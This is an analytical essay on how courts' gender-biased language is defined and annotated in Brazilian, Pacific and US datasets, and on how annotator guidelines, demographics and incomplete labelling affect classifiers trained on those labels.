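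In the US study, Wen-Yi and colleagues counted language as gender-biased if it fitted one of four themes about a woman on trial: her emotions, her sexuality, her betrayal of gender norms or her failings as a mother. Under these themes, annotators don't have to decide whether a description was true or whether it influenced the jury. But the lawyers who reviewed the labels applied a narrower definition. They did not accept 57 of the passages that only the classifier had flagged, 12 of them mainly because they were neutral questioning or a factual account of the case. For example, one speaker told the court that the defendant had "feigned hysteria" on an emergency call after her former husband's murder, which the lawyers treated as a description of the crime.

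### The breadwinner example

Sexton and Tozzi expected a positive label for their made-up test example, in which a judge takes two years off a man's sentence because he is his family's only breadwinner. They reasoned that the judge appeals to "the accused's patriarchal role in his family". The label may differ under the other definitions, and it can also change with the facts of the case.

| Version of the case | Brazilian definition | Pacific coding | US themes |
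|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence shows that the family lives on the man's income, and the law lets the judge consider this | Probably not biased | Stereotype, raised and used | No theme fits |
| The judge assumes that the man supports his family because he is a father | Biased | Stereotype, raised and used | No theme fits |
| The defence makes the argument and the judge rejects it | Not biased | Stereotype, raised but not used | No theme fits |
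| The offender is a woman who supports her family | Depends on the evidence and the law | Unclear, because the definition refers to a man | No theme fits |

*Republic v Tenamorua* (2021), a case from Kiribati, is close to the first row. A man pleaded guilty to sexual offences against his stepdaughter, including rape. The judge told him that he alone provided food for his family, who lived largely on copra and fish, and reduced his sentence by 5% for this. ICAAD coded the reduction as a gender stereotype. An annotator using the Brazilian definition could reasonably leave it unmarked if there was evidence of how the family lived and the law allowed the judge to consider it. *State v Koroivalu*, the Fijian case in which the judge apparently mentioned a man's eight children but not his income, is closer to the second row.

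ICAAD defines the Sole Breadwinner Argument as the notion that a man deserves a shorter sentence because his family depends on him for all or most of its income. The definition applies whether or not the family does. ICAAD accepts that the family's welfare matters, but thinks other government institutions are better placed than a sentencing court to protect it. In *Tenamorua*, it says, those institutions would have needed to make sure the man's wife and mother had food.

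This is a reasonable view of what courts are for, but it doesn't show that the judge relied on a stereotype. The same objection would apply to a shorter sentence for a mother who supports her family. The argument is presumably about gender because it treats providing for a family as a man's role, but a coder can apply the label without finding that assumption in the judgment. A better objection is that when a man attacks his wife or child, the court treats the victim's dependence on him as a reason to punish him less. A guideline based on this objection would cover violence within the family, but not an attack on a stranger by a man with children.

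Within one project, the description of a label can also change which statements count as gender bias. Sexton and Tozzi explain the stereotype label as meaning that the court gave undue weight to "perceived aspects of the victim's gender". Their breadwinner sentence doesn't mention the victim, so an annotator who had only this explanation would probably leave it unmarked, although Sexton and Tozzi expected it to be marked.

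None of the US themes fits the sentence, since they all concern women defendants. Even if the breadwinner is a woman, they don't fit, because none of them is about supporting a family. A prosecutor who accused her of neglecting her children by going out to work might be using the "bad mother" theme, but that would be a different statement.

The treatment of this argument could affect many labels, because it appears in nearly 20% of the Fijian cases, the highest rate in the region. The rate rose from 7.0% in 2000–2009 to 28.4% in 2010–2014, then fell to 17.0%.

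### Whether harmful language counts when the outcome was right

If a judge convicts a man of assaulting his wife and gives him the sentence the law requires, but adds that she should have known better than to provoke him, Benatti and colleagues would label the remark as biased. They accept that a valid decision with a legitimate outcome can contain biased language, but argue that this language undermines the legitimacy of the court's response, which should be unbiased and properly reasoned. They leave the question of how biased language relates to outcomes for later research.

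There are good reasons to count the remark. The woman has a right to a court that doesn't blame her for the assault, and lawyers and other judges may repeat its reasoning in later cases. Annotators also usually can't tell what the judge would have decided without the stereotype. In *Republic v Tawere* (2018), another case from Kiribati, a man had raped a girl who had passed out from drinking. According to ICAAD, the judge minimised the rape because she had been drinking, and this contributed to the credit the man received for apologising. The final sentence was two and a half years, but nobody can tell how much of the leniency came from blaming the girl and how much from the apology.

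The argument against counting careless remarks as bias is that readers usually take a count of biased decisions to mean that courts treated people unfairly. If a dataset gives careless remarks and reduced sentences the same label, a court could get a high bias score without having given anyone the wrong sentence. Appeal courts often uphold a decision if an error didn't affect the result, and a judge could fairly ask researchers to make the same distinction.

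A test based only on outcomes will miss some stereotypes, however, because a false belief about women can also lead to a harsher sentence. In *Koroivalu*, the judge cited a doctor's finding that the girl's hymen was not intact as evidence of how serious the offence was. ICAAD points out that an examination of the hymen can't show whether an assault happened. It treats the mistake as a misreading of medical evidence and doesn't list it among the contentious factors in the case, perhaps because it counted against the offender. An annotator looking for myths about women's bodies would surely want to mark it.

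Harmful language can also come from someone who is trying to help the woman. In the US study, the lawyers accepted a "bad mother" label for a speech that described a defendant's home as "disgusting and unsafe to live in". The speaker also said that she would be no danger to children if she spent her life in prison, and that nobody had given her the tools to be a good mother, which sounds like a defence lawyer asking the jury to spare her life. Yet the lawyers rejected the classifier's label for two other passages because they read them as the defence's answer to the theme. The definition needs a rule for such cases, or a count of biased passages could rise when a woman's own lawyer describes her difficulties.

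ICAAD records what someone argued separately from what changed the defendant's sentence, which is probably the best model for this problem. A third field could record biased language from the judge that had no visible effect on the sentence. A dataset with only two labels, biased and not biased, can't preserve these distinctions.

### Leniency towards women and stereotypes about men

Wen-Yi and colleagues report that most US studies find women receive more favourable sentences than men for comparable crimes, but that results for more violent crimes are inconclusive. Two theories explain these patterns through stereotypes. According to the chivalry theory, courts are lenient with women because they see them as a weaker sex in need of protection. According to the evil woman theory, women lose this advantage if they violate traditional gender roles, and courts may punish them more harshly than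 men for violent or seemingly masculine crimes.

If both theories are right, a lenient sentence and a harsh one can come from the same belief about how women should behave. An annotator who marks "she betrayed everything a mother should be" but not "a gentle mother like her could never be dangerous" will record only the stereotyping that hurts women. The US themes would mostly have the same effect, because three of the four cover only unfavourable portrayals. The fourth, emotions, includes descriptions of a defendant as remorseful, which could help her. Labels based on these themes can show how prosecutors attack women, but not whether stereotypes help women more often than they hurt them.

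The Brazilian definition is broader because, under it, a judge's perception of a gendered feature can help or harm anyone. Benatti and colleagues acknowledge that stereotypes aren't always negative and sometimes reflect real statistics about a group. They also note that people can face stereotypes because of their assigned gender, gender identity or the gender others perceive. In the Pacific, ICAAD includes only cases with female victims, so its figures don't show how courts treat male victims.

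Researchers who want to protect women may worry that counting lenient treatment of women as bias would confuse the issue. They can choose to study only stereotypes that harm women, as long as they say so when they report their results. But CEDAW is a poor reason to exclude stereotypes about men, since article 5(a) covers stereotyped roles for both sexes. Excluding them would also be a mistake because it would leave out the breadwinner argument, which relies on a stereotype about men that benefits the offender and often harms a woman. Annotators could record separately whom a stereotype describes and whom it harms.

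A lower average sentence for women doesn't prove that judges relied on a stereotype, though. A judge may give a woman a shorter sentence because she has no previous convictions, or because nobody else can look after the three children who live with her. Under the Brazilian definition, an annotator would have to check whether evidence supported the judge's reason, as with the male breadwinner.

### Whether relying on parental alienation is a sign of bias

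The dispute over parental alienation is harder because Brazilian judges must use the concept under Law 12.318 of 2010. The law defines an act of parental alienation as interference in a child's psychological development that leads the child to reject a parent or damages the bond between them. A parent, a grandparent or anyone else with authority over the child can commit it.

*Nota Técnica n° 10/2025* (Ministério Público Federal, 2025), from Brazil's federal prosecution service, describes how the country's parental alienation law works. Its examples of alienation include running a campaign to discredit the other parent, obstructing contact, withholding important information about the child and making a false complaint to prevent contact. If there are signs of alienation, the case gets priority and the judge can order urgent provisional measures. A judge who finds alienation can warn or fine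 the parent responsible, order psychological monitoring, give the other parent more time with the child or reverse custody. When shared custody isn't workable, the law favours the parent who makes it easier for the child to see the other parent.

Benatti and colleagues call the concept scientifically unsound. Citing research by Severi and Villarroel, they write that people use it in court against women who report sexual abuse or other violence against their children. They also associate the concept with stereotypes that question a woman's ability to care for a child, or the child's own behaviour, often because of conservative views about the family.

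But they don't seem to have marked bias whenever a judge relied on the concept. They marked it in only about 26% of their 49 decisions on parental alienation. Some of the other decisions may have rejected the alienation claim, so the figure doesn't show exactly where they drew the line. Still, a search for the words "parental alienation" would have given very different results from reading the judges' reasoning.

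Their definition also excludes statements based on statute, which sits uneasily with their view of parental alienation. A judge who finds parental alienation is applying a statute, so under a literal reading of the definition the finding would not count as biased, even if the statute itself rests on a stereotype. An annotator who applied CEDAW directly could label the same finding as biased, because the treaty requires states to change discriminatory laws as well as discriminatory rulings.

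Defenders of the law reject this criticism. In its *Carta aberta em defesa da Lei nº 12.318/2010, Lei da Alienação Parental*, the Brazilian Institute of Family Law (IBDFAM) distinguishes acts of alienation from the "parental alienation syndrome" proposed by Richard Gardner. It agrees that mental health bodies have never recognised the syndrome as a diagnosis, but points out that the law concerns harmful behaviour by adults and doesn't mention the syndrome. It also argues that psychological abuse can exist without a medical code, and that researchers had described parents turning children against the other parent since the 1950s, long before Gardner.

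IBDFAM also denies that parental alienation is specific to one gender. It cites an Australian survey in which mothers reported more exposure to alienating tactics than fathers did, and argues that no serious empirical study has shown the law is misused often enough to justify repealing it. The survey is weak evidence of how courts behave, because its participants were parents who identified themselves as victims of alienation. IBDFAM quotes with approval a statement in which the International Alliance of Women defends the concept but doesn't deny that innocent mothers lost their children in cases cited by critics.

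The figures on who faces accusations are also less conclusive than they look. Ministério Público Federal cites a study of 14 cases in which the alleged alienator was the mother in ten, the father in three and the paternal grandparents in one. Another study covered 50 cases from the Federal District. The father claimed to be the alienated parent in 76% of them, but the mother had custody in 87.2%. The parent with custody has more opportunity to obstruct contact. If most of the fathers were accusing the mother, mothers faced accusations somewhat less often than their share of custody would suggest. These figures can't show how many of the accusations were true, or how courts treated mothers who had reported abuse.

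The Ministério Público Federal opposes the law on legal grounds and leaves the psychological arguments to others. It thinks the law's terms are so unclear that courts interpret them differently, and that people misuse the law in domestic violence cases. It also considers the law unconstitutional because the law fails to protect children adequately. It quotes the São Paulo public defender's office, which distinguishes a parent who reports abuse based on some evidence from one who deliberately teaches a child to reject the other parent.

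This distinction would make a good annotation rule. Suppose a judge finds that a mother hid the child's new address and invented appointments to stop visits. That finding rests on evidence, whatever one thinks of the term "parental alienation". Now suppose another judge notes that the police couldn't prove a mother's abuse complaint and concludes that she made it out of spite. The complaint may still be true, and the judge has assumed her motive. Annotators should look closely at that assumption, especially if the judge relies on ideas about vindictive mothers. A separate field could record whether the court used the concept of parental alienation at all, so that researchers who think any reliance on it is biased could still count those cases.

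Brazil's parental alienation law may soon be repealed. On 11 November 2026, the lower house rejected an appeal that had blocked a repeal bill from going to the Senate, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara decide enviar ao Senado projeto que revoga lei sobre alienação parental*. The human rights ministry supports repeal, as do the national councils on health, human rights and children's rights. Câmara dos Deputados also lists the United Nations as a supporter. IBDFAM disputes this, saying that the report criticising the law came from an independent expert and that the UN never adopted it.

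The 2010 law remains in force because the bill still needs the approval of the Senate and the president. If the bill passes, judges will no longer be able to impose sanctions based solely on the law, according to Correio Braziliense's *Câmara envia ao Senado projeto que revoga Lei de Alienação Parental* (2026). An association of women lawyers had earlier challenged the law in the Supreme Court as unconstitutional. Weber (2021), the judge who reported on the case, voted that the association had no standing to sue, which doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional.

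If the 2010 law were repealed, the Brazilian definition would apply differently to new judgments, because a judge who used the same words could no longer cite the law. The existing labels cover decisions from 2012 to 2019, when the law was in force, so a classifier trained on them would apply an outdated legal standard to cases decided after the repeal.

### What kind of claim a bias label makes

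These disputes are hard to settle partly because "biased" is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Bernard Williams made the term well known in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), where his examples include treachery, brutality and courage. Whether an act was brutal depends on what happened, but calling it brutal also gives people a reason to object to it. Thin concepts, such as "good" and "wrong", evaluate without describing much. An annotator who calls a judge's remark biased is both describing the remark and criticising the judge for writing it.

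If the description in "biased" could be separated from the criticism, annotators could record the description and leave the criticism to readers. ICAAD's categories partly separate the two. A coder can record that a judge reduced a sentence because of a man's income without deciding whether that was wrong, because ICAAD has already decided. But applying ICAAD's category of "other contentious factors" requires the coder to decide what is just.

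Philosophers disagree about whether every thick concept can be split in this way. Those who doubt it argue that people can't apply the concept to a new case unless they understand the point of the criticism. A coder who had only memorised a list of bad arguments wouldn't know how to label one that wasn't on it. Williams thought that outsiders could learn to follow a community's use of a thick concept without sharing its values, as long as they understood why the community cared. If so, a former prosecutor could label cases accurately by ICAAD's standard even if they thought the standard was mistaken.

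In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), the philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova calls an empirical claim mixed if at least one of its variables is defined in a way that presupposes a value judgement. "Contentious factors shortened half of the sentences" is a mixed claim. Researchers have to count cases to find out whether it is true, but which cases they count depends on a view of what courts may consider.

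Alexandrova thinks researchers can make mixed claims, but she asks them to state the value judgements, check whether the results depend on the controversial ones, and consult the people affected. For example, ICAAD could count its Fiji cases again without the breadwinner argument as a factor. The share of cases with reduced sentences might still fall sharply after 2014, or much of the fall might disappear, depending on how many of the breadwinner cases also contained another factor.

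A bias label can be true regardless of the annotator's values if bias means treating people differently because of their gender. Suppose a judge would reduce a father's sentence because he supports his family, but wouldn't do the same for a mother who supports hers. That is a fact about the judge, whether or not the annotator objects to it. Under this definition, every passage would have one correct label. But a judgment seldom shows how the judge would have treated a defendant of a different gender, so labels based on the text alone would be guesses. Comparing sentences in closely matched cases might give better evidence. The definition also leaves out much of what the projects look for. A judge who gives the same reduction to breadwinners of either sex wouldn't count as biased, but ICAAD would still code the man's case as a stereotype.

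A label can also be true relative to a legal standard. "This judge used the Sole Breadwinner Argument, as ICAAD defines it" is true or false, and annotators who dislike the definition should still be able to agree on which. Researchers would then have to record which legal standard the gold labels apply, in which version and as of what date. They couldn't simply combine the Brazilian and Pacific datasets, since the same sentence can get opposite labels. If the standard is vague, some passages won't have a correct label, and "undecided" would be accurate for them.

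Some philosophers would say that a bias label is true in neither sense, because the evaluation in it expresses an attitude rather than stating a fact. On this view, the dataset records which people object to which passages, and a classifier's accuracy measures how well it predicts their objections. There would be no gold standard in the usual sense, and researchers would have to report whose reactions they had collected. Annotators could still be wrong about the facts, whatever their values. For example, an annotator might mark a remark because she thinks it is about the defendant when it is about a witness.

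Labels relative to a legal standard are the most useful for projects that tell courts they have breached a duty, because a judge can check the standard and dispute how the researchers applied it. The researchers still have to defend their choice of standard, because the 2010 law and CEDAW conflict. They could make their data useful to people who prefer another standard by recording the facts behind each label. For the breadwinner sentence, they could record that the judge cited the man's income, whether there was evidence that his family depended on it, and how much the judge reduced his punishment because of it. Researchers in Brazil and the Pacific could then each work out a label from the same entry.

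## Whether annotators and guidelines change what a classifier learns

The disputes over definitions affect a classifier only if different guidelines or annotators produce different labels for the same texts. Several experiments have tested this by changing either the guidelines or the annotators while keeping the texts the same. Most of those described here used tweets or online comments, which are short and often blunt. None used court decisions, where stereotypes are usually expressed politely and may depend on the law.

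### Short definitions and detailed guidelines

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish prescriptive guidelines, under which annotators apply one stated standard, from descriptive guidelines, under which they give their own views. To compare the two, the researchers randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful.

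| Instructions | Average agreement | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Asked whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Asked whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Asked the same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The middle row is probably the most useful for legal projects. People given a short definition agreed with each other no more than people asked for their own opinion, and the two groups tended to disagree about the same posts. Cook and Cusack's definition of a gender stereotype is one sentence long, so a project that gave annotators only that sentence might just collect their opinions. Annotators who use the Brazilian guideline or ICAAD's handbook presumably learn much of what to label from the examples.

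A guideline can also raise agreement by leaving out the hard cases. Hou (2024), in *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, ran a smaller comparison on 400 tweets, with two annotators in each condition. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.52 without criteria and 0.75 with them. But Hou's criteria count a tweet as toxic only if it is aggressive and clearly aimed at someone else, so ironic insults usually don't qualify. Doughman and Khreich got a similar score for gender bias by asking only about pronouns. A legal guideline built this way would catch a prosecutor who calls a woman a "heartless schemer", but not a judge who hints that a real victim would have left.

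The two pairs of annotators in Hou's comparison differed in training as well as instructions. Both annotators who used the criteria were trained linguistics students, while one of the other two was a marketing student. Agreement between members of different pairs was only 0.29 to 0.40, so the criteria, the training or both changed which tweets the annotators labeled toxic.

Annotators who use the same detailed guidelines can still differ in how strictly they label. The guidelines in *What Majority Labels Hide* described eight types of sexism, including victim blaming. In one Arabic dialect, the strictest of the three annotators marked 55% of the comments as sexist and the most lenient marked 33%.

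### Asking about facts or about a broken rule

The proposal to record the facts behind each label assumes that working out from those facts whether there was a violation gives the same answer as asking someone directly. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Judging facts, judging norms* and found that it did not hold.

They wrote four fictional codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, an apartment building's rules about dogs, and guidelines for comments on a forum. Each code banned three features, and an item broke the code if it had any of them. The forum, for example, banned threats, obscene language, and negative comments about characteristics such as race or gender. For each code, the team collected 2,000 images or comments, and 20 people labelled every item in each of two conditions:

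- **Factual questions.** Participants said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the code. The researchers then counted a violation if a participant had ticked any feature.
- **A question about the rule.** Participants read the code and said whether the item broke it. They then ticked the features that justified their answer.

Balagopalan and colleagues call the factual labels "descriptive", but Röttger and colleagues use the word differently. By Balagopalan's definition, all of Röttger's groups answered factual questions, because nobody had to decide whether a post broke a policy.

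The factual questions produced more violation labels for all four codes. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. The share of items whose labels differed significantly between the conditions ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. That share was 63% among meals on which the factual labels were divided.

Part of the gap could arise because someone who answers three questions has three chances to tick a box by mistake. With a 5% chance of a mistake on each question, about 14% of harmless items will count as violations. But this can't explain the whole gap, because people who had read the code also ticked 11 of the 12 individual features less often.

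Balagopalan and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. They told another group what the features were for, such as deciding whether clothes would suit an office or school, and this group's labels still differed from those of the people who applied the rule. Asking for the verdict before or after the features made no significant difference, nor did asking whether the code was broken or followed. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation because a wrong accusation can hurt someone, unlike a wrong description.

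The team then trained one classifier on each set of labels and tested both against the labels from people who had judged whether the rule was broken. The classifiers trained on factual labels were less accurate for all four codes and wrongly flagged more violations. On average, using factual labels reduced accuracy as much as adding random errors to 20–40% of the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the data. For comments, switching to labels from people who had judged the rule raised accuracy by about 5.5%, while switching to a larger model raised it by 2.1%.

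This comparison favours the rule labels because the researchers also used them as the correct answers. They wanted a system that reproduces human judgements about violations, and they leave open which way of judging is right. A court project has to choose a way of judging based on what it wants to claim. If ICAAD reports how often judges used the Sole Breadwinner Argument, as ICAAD defines it, factual questions are appropriate. If a project reports how often courts discriminated, lawyers should judge discrimination directly, since they may excuse some passages that contain a listed argument.

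The direction of the effect is probably the same for court decisions, because calling a judge biased is a serious accusation and annotators may hesitate to make it. The size is much harder to predict. The comments were the material closest to legal text, and they had the smallest share of items with significantly different labels. The gap might also be narrower among lawyers, who are used to checking each element of a rule before they reach a verdict, than among the crowd workers who took part. Finally, the codes avoided any feature that depended on someone's intentions, but annotators of judgments often have to work out why a judge said something.

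### Activists, crowd workers and demographic groups

*Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (Waseem, 2016) compared labels from feminist and anti-racist activists with labels from crowd workers on the same tweets. The crowd workers were more likely to call a tweet hate speech, and classifiers trained on the activists' labels performed better.

This is somewhat reassuring for projects such as ICAAD's, whose critics might expect committed advocates to find too much bias. The activists seem to have been the more careful group. But the better performance doesn't prove their labels were more accurate, because a classifier can also do well on labels that are just more consistent. The activists weren't lawyers either, so we can't conclude much from the result about whether legal training helps.

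Researchers have more often compared annotators by demographic group. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, studied 6,920 English and Spanish tweets that six people each had labelled as sexist or not. Their statistical model separated the effects of the tweet, the individual annotator and the annotator's demographic group. Gender and age had no significant effect, but the researchers report effects for ethnicity, region and education:

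| Group | Compared with | Odds of labelling a tweet sexist |
|---|---|---|
| Black annotators | White annotators | 5.50 times |
| Latino annotators | White annotators | 0.46 times |
| Annotators living in Africa | Annotators living in Europe | 0.06 times |
| Annotators with only a high school education | Annotators with a bachelor's degree | 0.63 times |

If a white annotator had a 50% chance of calling a tweet sexist, an otherwise similar Latino annotator would have about a 32% chance. The two largest effects are less dramatic than they look because they partly offset each other when they apply to the same person. In the model, a Black annotator living in Africa has about 0.3 times the odds of calling a tweet sexist that a white annotator living in Europe has. The result for Black annotators also seems not to be significant at the usual 5% level.

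The paper's figures don't support its claim that demographic factors account for only 8% of the variation in the labels. The model attributes a variance of 33.72 to the tweets, 5.54 to individual annotators and 0.30 to language. Models of this type also assume a fixed residual of about 3.29, which brings the total to 42.85. The paper's 8% is this residual's share of the total. The tweets account for about 79% and individual annotators for 13%, so the text did matter most. But the total includes no figure for demographic groups, and the 13% covers differences between annotators that their demographic groups didn't explain.

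In the same collection, *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) found that one annotator labeled 10.5% of their English tweets sexist, while another labeled 93% of theirs sexist. Each group of six annotators read a different set of about 57 tweets, so differences between the tweets explain some of this gap, but probably not most of it.

Newer studies differ on whether annotators' demographics affect their labels. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed four datasets of hateful, toxic or offensive comments. In two of them, no demographic characteristic had a clear effect by itself once the model allowed for differences between individuals. In the other two, annotators' attitudes mattered, such as how much they valued protecting vulnerable people from harm. Combinations of annotator and text also mattered. In one dataset,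 women seemed to give higher toxicity ratings than men to comments containing slurs about prostitution.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, conclude instead that gender and ethnicity consistently help to explain why annotators split into opposing camps. Their measure compares how divided a group is with how divided random groups of the same size are. On a scale from −1 to 1, it gave 0.09 for men and −0.24 for women in one dataset, but only 0.03 and −0.03 in another that had many more annotators per item. Their printed formula and their explanation of it seem inconsistent about what a negative score means, so the existence of a difference is safer to rely on than its direction.

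Both papers could be right, even though they use the same dataset. Maurer and colleagues mostly tested whether a group gives higher or lower ratings overall, while Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos looked for splits among annotators on each comment. If women rate one comment higher than men do and another lower, the differences cancel out in the average. Similarly, male and female annotators of court decisions might mark the same number of passages, but women might mark more remarks about a victim's sexual history and men more remarks about fathers.

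Balancing a legal annotation team by gender alone is therefore unlikely to achieve much. Researchers would probably learn more by asking annotators about their attitudes and professional experience, such as whether they have prosecuted or defended rape cases.

### How an annotator's habits get into the classifier

A classifier is trained on texts and their labels, without the annotators' reasons. Anything in the text that helps predict the label can therefore shift the boundary it learns between the two labels, including words that have nothing to do with bias.

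Suppose judges use stereotypes equally often in rape and domestic violence cases, but a project gives all its rape cases to a strict annotator, who marks 40% of passages, and all its domestic violence cases to a lenient one, who marks 20%. The classifier can reduce its training errors by giving higher scores to passages with vocabulary typical of rape cases. The researchers will then report that judges are more biased in rape cases, and the usual test won't reveal the mistake, because the same two annotators labeled the test passages.

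Maurer and colleagues found that, in one hate speech dataset, comments with a lot of slang, misspellings or non-Latin characters had by chance gone to more Hindu annotators, who tended to rate them as not hateful. A classifier trained on these labels could learn that misspelled comments are not hateful.

The US study of capital trials carried a similar risk because only one annotator read each transcript. A classifier could have learned to treat names and places from a heavily marked trial as signs of a stereotype. Relying on them wouldn't have raised its score, though, because the team tested it on a different trial. Projects can reduce the problem at the annotation stage by giving every annotator a random mix of cases.

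A classifier that relies on particular words can also make mistakes on a new kind of text. Mohammadi and colleagues trained a classifier that correctly labeled 77% of the English tweets and 79% of the Spanish ones. In English, it relied heavily on "slut", but also on "women", "girls" and "wife". A family court judgment may use "wife" in nearly every paragraph, so a classifier that relies on that word could flag much of the judgment.

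The word list can't separate the influence of the tweets' content from that of the annotators' demographics, although the researchers take it as evidence that content drove the classifier and demographics did not. If stricter people had labelled the tweets, the classifier might have relied on the same words but flagged more tweets. The list also covers only tweets that the classifier labelled correctly, so it leaves out the words that led to mistakes.

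Some differences between annotators fade in training. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Everyone had the same definitions, but the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts, such as both questions on one screen or one question at a time. The share of hate speech labels ranged from 26.8% to 33.5% depending on the layout.

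The team then trained a version of BERT on the labels from each layout. For hate speech, chance-corrected agreement was 0.48 to 0.60 between the majority labels from different layouts, but 0.75 to 0.84 between the trained classifiers. The classifiers presumably agreed more because isolated mistakes and one-off choices in the labels partly cancel out over thousands of examples. Classifiers also did no better when the test labels came from the same layout as their training labels.

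A habit that affects one type of passage won't cancel out this way, and neither will a change in the question itself, as the fictional codes showed. The US lawyers changed the question when they separated factual accounts of crimes from attacks on a woman as a mother, so the effect on a classifier is likely to be closer to what Balagopalan and colleagues found than to the small effects of a new screen layout.

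### The experiment that legal projects need

None of the legal projects described here asked different kinds of readers to label the same judgments under different guidelines. Such an experiment could use 1,000 passages from domestic violence appeals, with the full judgments available for context. Lawyers, gender specialists and lay readers would label every passage. Within each group, a randomly chosen half would use a detailed guideline with examples, and the other half would say only whether they personally found each passage biased.

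With five people in each of the six groups, the project would need 30 annotators. The lawyers in the US study took about a minute and a half per passage. At that pace, the labelling would take roughly 780 hours in total, plus time to read the judgments. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that about 20 annotators per item are enough to attribute disagreements to groups reliably, so 30 is a reasonable number, though five per group is few.

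Two additions would make the results easier to interpret. Annotators who use the guideline should record which rule they applied to each passage, because *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that most projects lose this information. All the annotators should also relabel 30 of the passages at the end, to see how practice changed their labels. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) did this with psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents.

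The researchers would then train one classifier on each group's labels and test each classifier against all six groups' labels. They would also need to split one group in half and train a classifier on each half's labels. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether two classifiers differ because of the guideline or only because different individuals labelled the passages.

| Possible result | What it would suggest |
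|---|---|
| The three kinds of readers disagree when they give their own opinion but agree under the detailed guideline | The written standard matters more than training, so projects could use cheaper annotators |
| Lawyers still label differently under the detailed guideline | Lawyers use knowledge that the guideline leaves out, such as what a statute allows |
| Gender specialists mark more passages than lawyers under both | Lawyers overlook stereotypes or specialists read too much into the text, and both groups need to discuss the passages to find out which |
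| The guideline changes which passages all three mark | Published rates of bias depend heavily on the definition |
| The labels differ but the classifiers behave alike | The differences are mostly scattered, or too subtle for this classifier to learn |
| The classifiers flag different numbers of passages but rank them in nearly the same order | The annotators differ mainly in strictness, and a new cut-off score would correct for it |
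| The classifiers rank the passages in different orders | The groups have different ideas of bias, and merging their labels would hide this |

A project could cheaply add a language model as another annotator. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) found that putting the human guidelines in the prompt substantially improved the labels from every model tested, so a model could also label under both conditions. But asking it to play a lawyer or a lay reader would be a poor substitute for recruiting them. When Mohammadi and colleagues gave GPT-4o a demographic profile to adopt, its accuracy went from 76% to 75% in English and from 75% to 77% in Spanish. Newer models may imitate people better, but researchers would still need labels from real lawyers to check this.

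The guideline would probably change the labels more than the annotators' gender or age would, judging by the work on social media. The effect of legal training is much harder to guess because none of these experiments varied it.

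## What incomplete labelling does to training and to measured accuracy

Annotators may read only some of the documents, and they overlook some biased passages in the ones they do read. Leaving documents unread does little harm if the ones they read are a random sample. Overlooking passages is worse, because the classifier then learns from biased text as if it were unbiased.

In Brazil, Benatti and colleagues annotated a random 160 of their 1,604 domestic violence decisions and trained their classifier only on those, so the unlabelled decisions didn't mislead it. Partial labelling mainly made the team's estimates less exact. About 18% of the annotated decisions contained bias, but with a sample of that size, the share in the whole collection could plausibly be from 12% to 24%. If the team had annotated 640 decisions and found the same share, the range would have been about 16% to 20%. The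 classifier would also have had more biased decisions to learn from than the roughly 29 in the sample.

Reading more documents doesn't reduce the share of biased passages that an annotator misses. An annotator who overlooks a third of them in 160 decisions will probably overlook about a third in 1,604. Even the 49 parental alienation decisions, which the Brazilian team annotated completely, could contain biased passages that nobody marked.

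Six of the 160 domestic violence decisions dealt with procedural matters outside the project's scope, so the team left every field for those decisions empty. An empty bias field can therefore mean either that the annotator found no bias or that nobody looked for it. Benatti and colleagues don't say whether they removed these six decisions before training. If they didn't, the classifier may have learned from them as examples of unbiased decisions.

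### Learning from positive and unlabelled examples

Researchers in other fields have studied missed positives for decades. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, started from a database of proteins known to help carry signals across cell membranes. Nobody had a list of proteins that don't. Any protein missing from the database might still have belonged in it, so they treated the rest as unlabelled instead of negative. A legal project can treat its unmarked passages the same way.

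Their main result needs two assumptions. Annotators never mark an unbiased passage, and every biased passage has the same chance, c, of getting a mark, whatever its wording. Elkan and Noto call the second assumption "selected completely at random". To get a mark, a passage must be biased and an annotator must notice it, so for a passage with a given text:

P(marked | text) = P(biased | text) × P(marked | biased, text) = P(biased | text) × c

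An ordinary classifier trained on marked and unmarked passages learns the probability that a passage is marked. It therefore underestimates the probability that a passage is biased, by the same factor each time.

| True probability that the passage is biased | Classifier's estimate if c = 0.8 | Classifier's estimate if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.475 |
| 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

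With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the classifier should flag the first two passages. If annotators marked 80% of the biased passages, it will flag only the first, and if they marked half, it will flag none. The estimates still rank the passages correctly, so a researcher who only wants to know which judgments to read first can use them as they are. A researcher who needs yes-or-no answers can lower the cut-off to 0.5 × c.

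To do that, the researcher needs to know c. Elkan and Noto estimate it by averaging the classifier's output over marked passages that it didn't see in training. If a passage is certainly biased, its true probability is 1 and the classifier's output should be c. In a simulation where c was 0.2, their estimate from 20 labelled examples was 0.193.

This method is less reliable for court decisions because it is often unclear from the wording whether a marked passage is biased. If the true probability of bias averages 0.8 over the marked passages and c is 0.5, the estimate of c will be 0.4. A project that had marked 100 passages would conclude that its documents contained 250 biased passages instead of 200.

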